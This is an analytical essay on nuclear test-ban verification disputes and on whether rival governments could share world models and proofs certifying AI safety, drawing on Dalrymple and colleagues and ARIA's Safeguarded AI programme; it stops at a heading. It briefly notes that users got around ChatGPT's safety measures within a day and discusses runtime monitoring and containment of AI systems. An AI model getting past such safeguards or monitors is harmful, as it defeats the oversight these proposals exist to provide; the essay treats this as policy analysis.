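In June 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the calibration data promised in 1974, each giving the other the yields of five past tests. The United States then refused to publish the Soviet yields, and the Natural Resources Defense Council and a lawyers' group sued under the Freedom of Information Act. In a sworn statement, Cochran reported that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had told him Moscow had suggested publication and the Americans had declined. The former American ambassador to the talks declared that the two sides had never agreed on release, but did not say which side had objected.

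The Department of Energy argued that Cochran's account of the Soviet position was hearsay, but it would not reveal what it knew of that position because the diplomatic exchanges were confidential. The court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved. Meanwhile, American officials could calibrate their models with yields that outside seismologists were not allowed to see, including those who had been right about the site correction.

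In 1989 the Soviet scientists Bocharov, Zelentsov and Mikhailov published a list of 96 underground tests at Semipalatinsk between 1961 and 1972, with exact yields for 22 of them. Skeptics had warned that Moscow might supply false yields, so the list was useful only if someone could check it.

Sykes checked the newly published yields against a magnitude-yield relation he had fitted without them, using other explosions of announced yield around the world and correcting for differences in how the rock beneath each site absorbs waves. The three largest explosions on the list that were useful for this, at 125, 140 and 165 kt, were in three different parts of Balapan, and all fell close to his line once he corrected for their location. From P and Lg waves, he estimated 138 kt for the test listed at 140 kt and 154 kt for the one listed at 165 kt. For a test listed at 16 kt, P waves gave 18 kt. A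 government faking the yields would have had to change them all by the same proportion to keep them consistent with each other, and the whole set would then have missed Sykes's line.

Van der Vink and Paine report a second check that used Lg waves from four of the listed explosions, recorded by a seismic array in Norway. The resulting yield estimates all agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3, even though the signals were weak and had travelled thousands of kilometres.

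None of the published tests had taken place under the 150 kt limit, so the list could not show directly whether the Soviets had kept to it, but it made estimates of later tests more credible. Sykes found that five explosions at Balapan between 1976 and mid-1988 had average estimates above 150 kt, from 157 to 170, though all were consistent with a true yield of 150 kt. The estimates also bunched around 138 kt, much as American tests bunched a little below the limit. Sykes acknowledged that his method couldn't rule out violations of 10 percent or less, but it did detect a test of 193 kt from July 1973, before the limit applied, and repeated tests at 300 kt would have been obvious.

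Yields for the Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya, came later and were less reliable. *Multivariate Seismic Calibration for the Novaya Zemlya Test Site* (Fisk, Gray and McCartor, 1992) took them from a bar chart that a Soviet official had presented at a meeting in Norway in 1991, by measuring the bars. All 20 explosions after the limit took effect came out at 144 kt or less. But the chart included a July 1972 test that never happened, and showed two explosions of around a megaton in October 1975 as tiny ones. Seismologists noticed the errors, and Soviet scientists confirmed them. The errors look clerical, because the yields for the later tests were mostly higher than Western seismologists had estimated, and a government trying to disguise its tests would probably not have overstated them. They still show why a monitor should check a rival's calibration data against its own recordings.

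### The 1990 protocol

The two governments replaced the 1974 protocol with a much longer one in 1990. It allows both methods and gives them equal weight. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017), its main terms depend on the planned yield:

| Planned yield | What the other side may do |
|---|---|
| Above 35 kt | Inspect the site |
| Above 50 kt | Measure the yield on site with a hydrodynamic method such as CORRTEX, and seismically |

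The parties must also exchange geological data about their test sites. For the seismic measurements, the protocol designates three stations inside the Soviet Union, at Arti, Obninsk and Novosibirsk. It calls for an Lg signal nine times as strong as the background noise, and Cochran warned that nobody knew whether the stations would record one from tests at Novaya Zemlya. Future Soviet tests were most likely to happen there, because the government had announced that it would phase out testing in Kazakhstan, where a large protest movement had formed after two tests leaked radioactive gas in February 1989.

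Cochran nevertheless urged the Senate to approve the treaty quickly. He thought the extra accuracy was welcome but unnecessary. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September, and ratification was complete on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya on 24 October, so the arrangements for measuring Soviet explosions came into force after Soviet testing had ended.

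### Whether the experiment changed minds

The Center for Nonproliferation Studies and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation both credit the Joint Verification Experiment with making the protocol possible and so bringing about ratification. The order of events is consistent with this. The experiment also brought the two countries' weapons laboratories together for the first time, which probably made it easier to write detailed rules for drilling holes next to each other's bombs.

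Some of the most important conclusions came before the results. On 14 September, the day of the second explosion, Reagan called CORRTEX "our preferred method" and announced that the experiments had demonstrated its effectiveness (Reagan Library, 1988). Analysts can hardly have finished comparing the methods by then. Independent experts, including those at the Office of Technology Assessment, already doubted the charges.

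The experiment also required the Soviet Union to let American weapon scientists drill at Semipalatinsk and the United States to let Soviet ones into Nevada, which would have been remarkable a few years earlier. Both governments had agreed to this in principle at a summit eight months before the first joint measurements. The same thaw in relations led them to exchange yields, which they could have done at any time since 1974.

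The experiment probably mattered most to officials who had publicly accused the Soviets and needed a reason to stop. It gave them an American measurement of a Soviet test, and the Bush administration softened the charge 17 months later. But the government had been raising its site correction since long before the experiment, so the experiment can't be the only reason for the change.

It did not settle the argument over how far to limit testing. When the Bush administration sent the treaty to the Senate, it said the new measures would have to be in use for an unspecified period before it could consider further restrictions.

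## Shared measurements and national judgements under the comprehensive ban

The 1990 protocol settled how the two superpowers could measure each other's explosions just as Soviet testing ended. A few years later, the states that negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty instead agreed on a network of instruments and standard methods for turning recordings into a list of events, but each government kept the right to decide what those events were. Seismologists had built most of this shared system over the previous twenty years, while several of their governments were still testing.

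### The Group of Scientific Experts

After 1958, seismologists continued to meet occasionally in Geneva at the intergovernmental disarmament conference. Two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded after a meeting in July 1973 that such gatherings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a standing group with clear instructions from governments. Several countries supported the idea, and on 22 July 1976 the conference created the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE). Console (2025), a former Italian member of the group, recounts this history in *The GSE Story*.

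The group's task was to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, the communications between them, and the centres that would process the data. It did not have to say whether a ban was desirable. In 1958 the two sides never settled whether an agreement among scientists would oblige their governments to stop testing, but this group could agree on a data format without committing anyone to a treaty.

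The Soviet Union and most of its allies missed the first session, in August 1976, but joined within a year. A photograph from March 1978 shows an "I. Passetchnik", apparently the Ivan Pasechnik who had argued in 1959 that American seismographs distorted the waves. By 1986 a Chinese expert was attending too. At every session, one American member invited the whole group to a reception at his hotel.

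The group kept working while President Reagan was accusing Moscow of likely violations. It had long mandates and chose its own chairmen, and national institutes paid for much of the work. Its leaders later credited these conditions with its success.

### Three worldwide trials

The group began with two levels of data. Level I was the set of measurements an analyst at each station read off the recording, such as a wave's arrival time and amplitude. Stations could send these by telex over the network that weather services used. Level II was the recording itself, which a station would send only on request.

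Exchanging Level I data took few resources, but the data depended on the analyst's choices. If someone at a Soviet or American station left out a weak signal, nobody elsewhere could tell. In August 1986 the Soviet Union itself proposed exchanging Level II data, and the group's second trial included them.

| Trial | Dates | Data exchanged | Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1984 | Level I | Up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
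| Second | 1991 | Levels I and II, about 3 megabytes a day | The same centres |
| Third | January 1995 to February 2000 | Data collected and processed in real time | One prototype centre in Arlington |

With several centres, each side had one it could trust, but the centres could produce different lists of events from the same data. With a single centre, everyone had to accept one set of methods. More than 50 countries helped with the third trial by running stations, supplying data or sending staff to Arlington, so many governments had their own people inside the system. The Arlington centre's bulletins eventually listed 99,212 events.

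Most of those events were natural earthquakes, whose magnitudes had no bearing on any country's compliance. That probably made agreement easier than in 1959, when every choice about which stations to keep changed the case for or against a treaty.

The group held its last meeting in August 1996, the month before the UN adopted the treaty. The Arlington centre then handed its software to the new organisation in Vienna in stages, finishing early in 2002.

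### From a recording to a bulletin

The treaty's International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities when complete, and the CTBTO (2026) had certified 307 of them by February 2026. Besides seismic stations, the system has underwater sensors, instruments that detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and stations that sample the air for radioactive particles.

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes how the seismic part works. When the network is complete, every point on the continents should have at least three of its 50 primary stations within 20 degrees, or about 2,200 km. Software at the data centre in Vienna compares the average ground movement over a short period with the average over a longer one, and records a signal when the ratio passes a threshold. It then searches the globe for places and times that would explain the signals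 at several stations. After three rounds of this, analysts correct the automatic list and add events it missed. About 60 percent of the events in their final bulletin come from the automatic list.

The same rules apply to every event, so no government can choose the stations for a disputed one. But a method that many governments share is slow to change. Kitov estimates that the bulletin for the region around Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, is complete only above about magnitude 4. He and others have developed a way to find smaller events by searching new recordings for the shape of a signal from an earlier event nearby. Kitov, who is promoting his own method, reports that experienced analysts used it in trials to add 50 to 70 percent more events that met the centre's own criteria. The official bulletin still omits them because the centre has no procedure for adding them.

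### Screening out earthquakes

Most events in the bulletin are earthquakes, and few governments want to examine all of them. The data centre therefore applies event screening, a standard statistical filter that removes events that are very probably natural. For example, an event may be too deep for anyone to have drilled to, or its surface waves may be too strong for an explosion with P waves of that size. The filter could not rule out an explosion for the remaining events, but it does not classify them as explosions.

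Where to set the cut-off is a decision about risk. A filter that removes more events leaves governments with fewer harmless ones to examine but may discard a real test. In 1977 the American panel that corrected estimates of Soviet yields made a similar choice and built it into a secret constant. Under the treaty, a government that dislikes the standard filter can apply its own to the same data.

*Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) explains that the treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement on the nature of any event to the member states. The protocol also makes no provision for calculating yields. The CTBTO can still comment in public. After two earthquakes of about magnitude 4 in Iran in October 2024, it announced that they were consistent with earlier earthquakes in the area. More than 25 stations had recorded them, and the finding was easy to defend.

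The system has also detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. Seismologists can separate these tests from earthquakes in the region by comparing P waves with Lg waves. The comparison needs a reasonably clear signal, which was missing in the most serious dispute so far.

### The signal of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of hiding it by decoupling in a large cavity. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China violated its obligations as a signatory. In 2019 the State Department reported only that China "probably carried out" tests or experiments the year before.

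Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, responded the same day that its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. He added that the system can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, argued that Floyd's statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation is groundless. The statement does not demonstrate this, because by Floyd's figure the network could have missed a small or well-muffled test.

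On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 GMT. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* quotes Yeaw as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He also called the data "entirely not consistent with an earthquake", according to Ammon News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*.

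Floyd then confirmed that the network had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart, but said the data were not enough to assess their cause. Strictly, this does not contradict his first statement, which concerned only events with the characteristics of a nuclear test. Osugi still finds it unclear why the organisation took eleven days to mention the two events.

NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, found the same signal, with P waves that were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But NORSAR warned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when the evidence comes from one good station, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. That conclusion is the most convincing reading of the public evidence.

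The location is also uncertain. Floyd's coordinates put the two events about 60 km apart, and Osugi places them well over 100 km from the test site. Rombach (2026), in *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests*, suggests that the second event was the collapse of the cavity after the explosion. Both events would then have happened in the same place, and the published coordinates would be wrong by tens of kilometres. Coordinates from a single station may well be that inaccurate, but then the evidence that the events happened at Lop Nur is also weaker.

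Other searches did not settle the matter. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* neither supported nor disproved the charge. Kitov reprocessed three days of data from the region and found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June, where the official bulletin listed only one. Most were in places with known earthquake or industrial activity. He had only the date of the alleged test to guide him, and no analyst had reviewed the automatic results.

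A larger event would have been easier to classify. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event near the test site looked more like those of earlier earthquakes than those of past nuclear tests. That event's signal was roughly a hundred times stronger than the one in 2020.

### How large a hidden explosion

The yield should not matter under a total ban, but it became an issue again because small chemical explosions are legal, as are subcritical experiments, in which nuclear material does not sustain a chain reaction. Seismic waves alone cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear, and Osugi points out that nobody has announced detecting radioactive particles from the event.

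The table lists four possible yields for a tamped explosion, along with each yield multiplied by the decoupling factor of 20 to 40 that Liang gives for hard rock. The tamped yields in the first and last rows come from applying the magnitude-yield relations for the Soviet site at Balapan and for Nevada to magnitude 2.75.

| Basis of the estimate | Yield if tamped | Yield if decoupled in hard rock |
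|---|---|---|
| Balapan relation | about 5 tons | about 110 to 220 tons |
| NORSAR, as Osugi reports it | 3 to 15 tons | 60 to 600 tons |
| State Department, as Rombach reports it | 10 tons | 200 to 400 tons |
| Nevada relation | about 36 tons | about 720 to 1,440 tons |

The first and last rows are only illustrations, because seismologists fitted both relations to far larger explosions at other sites. The two rows differ by a factor of almost seven, so borrowing constants from another country's rock is still a problem.

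Rombach argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions used in permitted experiments are smaller. But this estimate assumes that China decoupled the explosion. If it did not, the yield was about 10 tons, which a chemical explosion could explain. The explosion's military significance also depends on this assumption. Liang cites the National Academies' finding that tests below 100 tons are useful for checking weapon safety and developing simple low-yield devices, while tests between 100 tons and 1 kt could help improve more advanced designs.

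### A treaty without its inspectors

The treaty offers three ways to pursue such a case, but none is available until it comes into force. A government can demand clarification from the other side, directly or through the organisation. It can request an on-site inspection. States can also announce large chemical explosions in advance (those above 300 tons, according to Osugi) so that nobody mistakes them for nuclear tests. In this case, an inspection might have found radioactive traces, but the inspectors would first have needed a better idea of where to look.

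The number of ratifications had not risen by August 2026, according to Rombach. Of the nine states holding up the treaty, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. The ninth, Russia, withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted parity with the United States. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, and prospects for ratification have since worsened. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. The European Leadership Network's *Tried and tested* (2025) reports that the United States then voted against a UN resolution supporting the treaty for the first time, and was the only country to do so.

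### What national verdicts gain and lose

Because governments judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test, rivals can join the system without trusting each other's judgement or accepting an international judge. China and the United States both signed the treaty and share the cost of the monitoring, although Rombach reports that the American payment for 2026 was still outstanding. The organisation can also publish findings that embarrass either side without declaring anyone guilty. Its February statements undercut the American accusation and then China's claim that the accusation was baseless.

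Shared measurements also help outsiders. In the 1980s they could not properly check the American charge against Moscow because the constants were secret. In 2026 a Norwegian institute could examine the disputed signal within days and explain how little it proved. The American government may have other evidence, but Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether it did. Any such evidence would be outside the shared system, and China could not respond to it.

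The main drawback of having no international verdict is that nobody can settle a disputed case. Each side can quote the part of the record that suits it, and accusations accumulate. The European Leadership Network notes that Russia has also accused the United States of low-yield testing. An international verdict would probably not have helped with the 2020 event, however, because an honest judge would have had to find the evidence insufficient, as NORSAR did.

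More evidence would require cooperation of the kind the superpowers managed in 1988, when each measured an explosion at the other's site. The Biden administration invited China and Russia, among others, to send observers to the Nevada site, but both declined. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (Singh, 2026) reports that the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, set off an underground chemical explosion on 30 September 2026 to improve its detection of decoupled tests. The results may make American estimates more precise, but Beijing has little more reason to accept them for Lop Nur than Moscow had to accept Nevada's constants for Kazakhstan.

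## Building an AI world model that rival governments could share

Under the test ban treaty, governments share recordings, and each interprets them for itself. Governments that exchanged safety proofs for AI systems would also have to accept a common world model. Dalrymple and colleagues, seventeen researchers including the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describe what such a model would need to contain.

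The group wants proofs because testing can miss serious faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. A proof covers every situation the world model allows, not only those somebody thought to test. The group would still use tests, partly because nobody knows when AI systems will reach each higher level of danger.

### Six levels of world model

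The group ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it were built. The table also lists what a rival government could examine at each level. The causal models in the middle rows describe what influences what, so they can predict the effect of an action.

| Level | World model | What a rival could examine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions stay buried in the training data | Almost nothing |
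| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | Its past predictions |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models that people have written | Whether it gives weight to the rival's own models |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Every assumption |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they faithfully simplify the laws of physics | The proof, and the data on starting conditions |
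| 5 | None, because the proof holds in every possible world | Only the safety specification |

A rival government would probably insist on Level 3 or above, since below that it would be relying on software its opponent had trained. Level 4 would take a huge amount of computation. Developers can mix levels in one system, for example by modeling the sensors strictly and the people nearby more loosely, but the guarantee is then only as good as the weakest model the proof depends on.

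### Uncertainty with and without probabilities

Engineers know from records roughly how often a power station breaks down, so they can give a breakdown a probability. They have no such records of how drivers will charge electric cars under a pricing scheme that nobody has tried. Uncertainty that people can express in probabilities is called Bayesian, and uncertainty that they can't is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to handle both, and define it as a function:

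m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

S is the set of possible states of the world, A the actions open to the AI system, and O the observations it may receive. Δ(O × S) is the set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. The P means that the model can return a set of these distributions instead of one. The probabilities within each distribution represent Bayesian uncertainty. The model represents Knightian uncertainty by returning several distributions without assigning probabilities to them, so the system has to be safe under all of them.

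The group doubts that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. Its model would therefore include a range of things a person might do, and the proof would have to hold for each of them.

### What a certificate proves

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding plan for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives a sample specification. In words, it amounts to:

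P(the AI system harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 1 in 10,000

A certificate proves that a specification like this holds in the world model, for every starting condition the model allows. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the system had done nothing, so the model must supply that half of the comparison, even after the event.

Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one. A rival government could write its own checker, so it would not have to trust the person or AI system that found the proof.

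### A certificate for a power grid

Grid operators keep backup power stations running at part load in case supply falls short, and these stations often burn gas or coal even when there is plenty of wind and sun. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) argues that AI controllers could reduce this waste, but only with proofs that they keep voltage and backup power within set limits. A mistake could do serious harm. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal led to at least eight deaths.

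Suppose two rival states have connected power grids, so a blackout in one can spread to the other. One state wants an AI system to run its part of the grid and offers its neighbour a certificate.

The world model contains two power stations of 500 megawatts (MW) each. According to past records, each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in any given hour, and the model assumes they fail independently. Demand may exceed the forecast by up to 100 MW. The operator attaches no probabilities to that range, so the proof must cover the worst case. The specification allows at most a one-in-10,000 chance of a shortfall in any hour.

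The AI system always keeps 600 MW in reserve. If one station fails while demand is 100 MW above forecast, the reserve just covers the gap, so only a double failure causes a shortfall:

P(shortfall) = 0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in 1,000,000

This is a hundred times better than the specification requires. The neighbour runs its own checker and finds no mistake in the proof, but objects to the model.

| Neighbour's objection | Change to the model | Worst-case chance of a shortfall per hour |
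|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.01 in 10,000 |
| The records understate failures | Each station fails in 1 hour out of 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both stations use the same gas pipeline | When one fails, the other fails too 20 percent of the time | 2 in 10,000 |
| Car owners may all charge at once | Demand can exceed the forecast by 150 MW | 20 in 10,000 |

The certificate barely holds if the failure rate is wrong by a factor of ten. But if the demand range is wrong by only 50 MW, a single failure is enough to cause a shortfall, and the risk is twenty times the limit. The original proof remains valid in both cases.

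The neighbour could also dispute the specification. A chance of one in 10,000 per hour adds up to a 58 percent chance of at least one shortfall in a year. Dalrymple mentions that nuclear safety standards often require the chance of a dangerous failure to be below one in 10,000 per year. Even the certified chance of one in a million per hour adds up to nearly 1 percent a year.

Dalrymple and colleagues would have the operator monitor the system for signs that the world model is wrong and switch to a trustworthy backup controller if any appear. This would help with demand, because the operator could notice a forecast error of 110 MW on a day when both stations were working. It would help little with the pipeline, because if the neighbour is right that both stations will fail together nearly twice a year instead of once in 114 years, the first clear sign would be a shortfall.

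The two governments may not need to settle who is right, because a world model can contain a set of distributions. They could include both sides' versions and require a proof that holds for all of them. A reserve of 1,150 MW would cover a double failure on a day when demand was 150 MW above forecast. That is nearly twice the original reserve, which defeats much of the purpose of using AI. A hostile neighbour could also keep adding unlikely dangers until no useful system could pass, so the two sides would still need a way to decide which versions belong in the set.

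### Proofs are getting easier

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even fairly simple properties of software was very laborious, and they expected AI to take over much of the work. In November 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

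In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that a theory of the carriers of the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined, which Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) discusses in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. Physicists still need experiments to find out whether nature behaves as the theory predicts, just as the grid operator needs measurements to find out whether its two stations fail independently.

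Proofs about AI controllers may remain difficult for a while. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, warns in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan published in May 2026, that directly proving that a neural network keeps a grid stable may be out of reach. Ammann hopes to train AI systems to find compact mathematical objects whose existence implies stability and which are much easier to check. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

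### Objections to the world model

The researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that formal verification only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work out directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every plan for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer, particularly between rivals, since the neighbour could object to the assumption about independent failures only because the operator had written it down. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if nobody can model the world well enough to guarantee some property, then presumably no other method can ensure it either. This is less persuasive, because a method can make a system safer without guaranteeing anything. People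 may also trust a precise proof too much when it rests on a poor model.

The group also argues that accurate models must be possible if advanced AI is dangerous, since a system that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict their effects. But an accurate model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form people can't read. The group accepts that accuracy and readability may conflict, and a rival government would want both.

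Biology is a harder case than the grid. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology lack a complete set of written rules from which to prove outcomes, and that accurate models and data are hard to get. One of the group's examples is an AI system that screens requests for synthetic DNA and rejects any sequence that could help produce a pathogen. Its world model would have to describe how molecular structure relates to disease, which nobody fully understands. The group concedes that even perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They would infer those facts from data and allow generously for error. A cautious screen could reject everything that resembles a known pathogen, which would be useful but would guarantee little about unfamiliar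 ones.

Modelling people as a range of possible behaviours works for electricity demand, where the controller mostly needs to know the total, but not for a chatbot. If the model allows people to react to advice in any way, almost any advice could end in harm, and the only chatbot anyone could prove safe would be one that never answers. The group acknowledges that a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model and that people disagree about what counts as harm.

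Software seems easier because programmers can specify exactly what a program should do, though nobody has written down the intended behaviour of much old software. The group suggests using AI to infer it from the code. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The group proposes extending the proofs down to the chips and sensors and adding a way to detect tampering. Those proofs would require a model of the hardware, which could also be wrong.

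No certificate can prove anything about the physical world without a model, and the group does not claim otherwise. The group would rely on thoroughly tested physical theories and forbid the AI system from creating conditions in which those theories might fail.

### What ARIA has built

ARIA committed £59 million to the Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in 2027. Dalrymple's original goal was a "gatekeeper", a workflow that would let an AI system operate only after a checker accepted a proof of its safety. ARIA wanted demonstrations in physical systems such as power grids. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), limited the first applications to fields that scientists already understood and could predict "in principle", which excluded many of the critics' hardest cases.

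According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), ARIA chose nine teams for this work. One of them, SAGEflex, is studying how AI could coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's grid. Grid operators had not adopted the learning method the team planned to use because it lacked safety guarantees. The team's first tasks were to write safety specifications and a graded series of test problems. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. ARIA also funded theorists to develop a common language for world models, specifications and certificates. Its *Funded projects* lists 22 such projects.

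The programme changed direction in November 2025, when ARIA cancelled its £18 million machine-learning part. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money into tools for writing models and checking proofs. It then dropped the planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, but let existing projects run to their scheduled end.

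ARIA's programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives part of the reasoning. The agency had hoped that developers might keep high-risk AI off the open market and that gatekeepers could then offer a safer way to use it, but it concluded that AI progress had proved this wrong. By December 2026 it was spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices.

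Verified software has a good record. In HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, it withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But ARIA's new focus on verified software largely avoids the question of shared world models. ARIA left such software out of its 2024 call because experts already thought it possible and valuable. The agency also noted that the world model in such work is implicit in the specification. ARIA has announced no certified AI controller running on a real grid.

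### Certificates between governments

Dalrymple and colleagues give one paragraph to the idea that certificates could help parties who distrust each other. They expect the parties to audit a common specification, but they do not discuss how rivals would agree on a world model.

Dalrymple's 2024 plan included a simple game-theoretic model of rival powers choosing whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with safety guarantees. Dalrymple argued that cooperation could become stable if this approach made the world safe enough within 15 years and meanwhile earned more than 5 percent of what unconstrained AI could. The powers would agree on a method of building AI, but the plan does not describe them exchanging certificates. By May 2026 Ammann considered timely international agreement on the gatekeeper approach less likely, and the programme turned to making society more resilient.

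Ammann still lists the transfer of certificates between organisations as an open problem. The recipient needs good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system actually running, while the sender may need to keep details secret. For secrecy, Ammann points to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. These would help to hide the design of the AI system but would help much less with the world model, because the neighbour in the grid example has to judge the model itself. A hostile state could also use a full account of which power stations share a pipeline to choose where to attack.

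Ammann's examples are a regulator accepting a company's safety case and one team building on another's verified component. Proposals for international AI agreements have multiplied since 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews them and recommends a treaty of its own. There is no public record of rival governments negotiating a world model for an AI system, or of one giving another a safety certificate to check.

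## Whether the seismic precedent applies to AI world models

Since no rival governments have negotiated a world model for an AI system, the test ban can only serve as an analogy. The argument for using it has four steps:

1. If the parties to an agreement can't directly observe what they have limited, any judgement on compliance depends on a model.
2. Between 1958 and 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union disputed their models in a few recurring ways. They argued over which data to use, whether constants from one place hold in another, how a cheat might behave, how much error to allow, and who could revise the model or act as judge.
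3. World models for AI have the features that caused those disputes.
4. Rivals who exchange safety certificates should therefore expect similar disputes, and the remedies that helped in seismology should help them too.

### How far nuclear verification depended on models

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the analogy. According to the paper, nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no accepted way of detecting harm before it happens. This overstates how objective nuclear verification has been, since in 1959 the two delegations fitted different lines to the same recordings. But the paper is right about AI, and the lack of an accepted method probably makes disputes more likely.

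Other nuclear agreements needed much less modelling. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the superpowers tracked each other's missiles by satellite and later sent inspectors, who mostly took simple measurements. Inspectors at civilian nuclear plants check the owners' records of their material. The disputes in step 2 therefore come from a single, unusual case, and the argument applies mainly to AI agreements that also depend on modelling. An agreement to count AI chips in declared data centres would resemble the missile treaties, but a certificate for an AI system that runs a power grid depends on at least as many assumptions as a yield estimate did.

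Baker is fairly hopeful because the strongest monitoring system for each type of nuclear agreement has no known major failure, and all of these systems grew out of weaker ones. Baker recommends building an incomplete system for AI early, with the authority to close its gaps later, and developing ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. But Baker's tally of failures covers violations that monitors missed, whereas the worst known failure in the test ban case was a public accusation in the 1980s against a government that had probably kept to the limit.

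### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Governments that fear dangerous AI would like to limit the capabilities of AI systems. They can't measure a system's capabilities before it exists, so most proposals instead limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train the system. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines a compute threshold as the quantity above which a violation becomes possible. Compute relates to capability roughly as seismic magnitude related to explosive yield, in that a monitor can measure compute but needs a formula to estimate capability from it.

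*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of this kind for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any run above 10²² FLOP. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a monitored site. A 16-chip cluster would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

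The draft cites the 150 kt limit of 1974 as a precedent and argues that numerical caps prevent disputes over vague wording. They do, but they move the dispute to the seismic model used to estimate yields. The United States and the Soviet Union hardly disagreed about what 150 kt meant, but they argued for 14 years about whether Soviet tests had exceeded it.

The draft also deals well with the old problem of judging purpose. It presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence, so inspectors need not determine what a developer intended. The treaties of 1974 and 1976 did much the same when they counted every nuclear explosion inside a declared test site as a weapon test.

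Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly. They settle for limiting compute, which they call "an available proxy", because nobody can confidently predict a new system's capabilities before training it.

### A constant that expires

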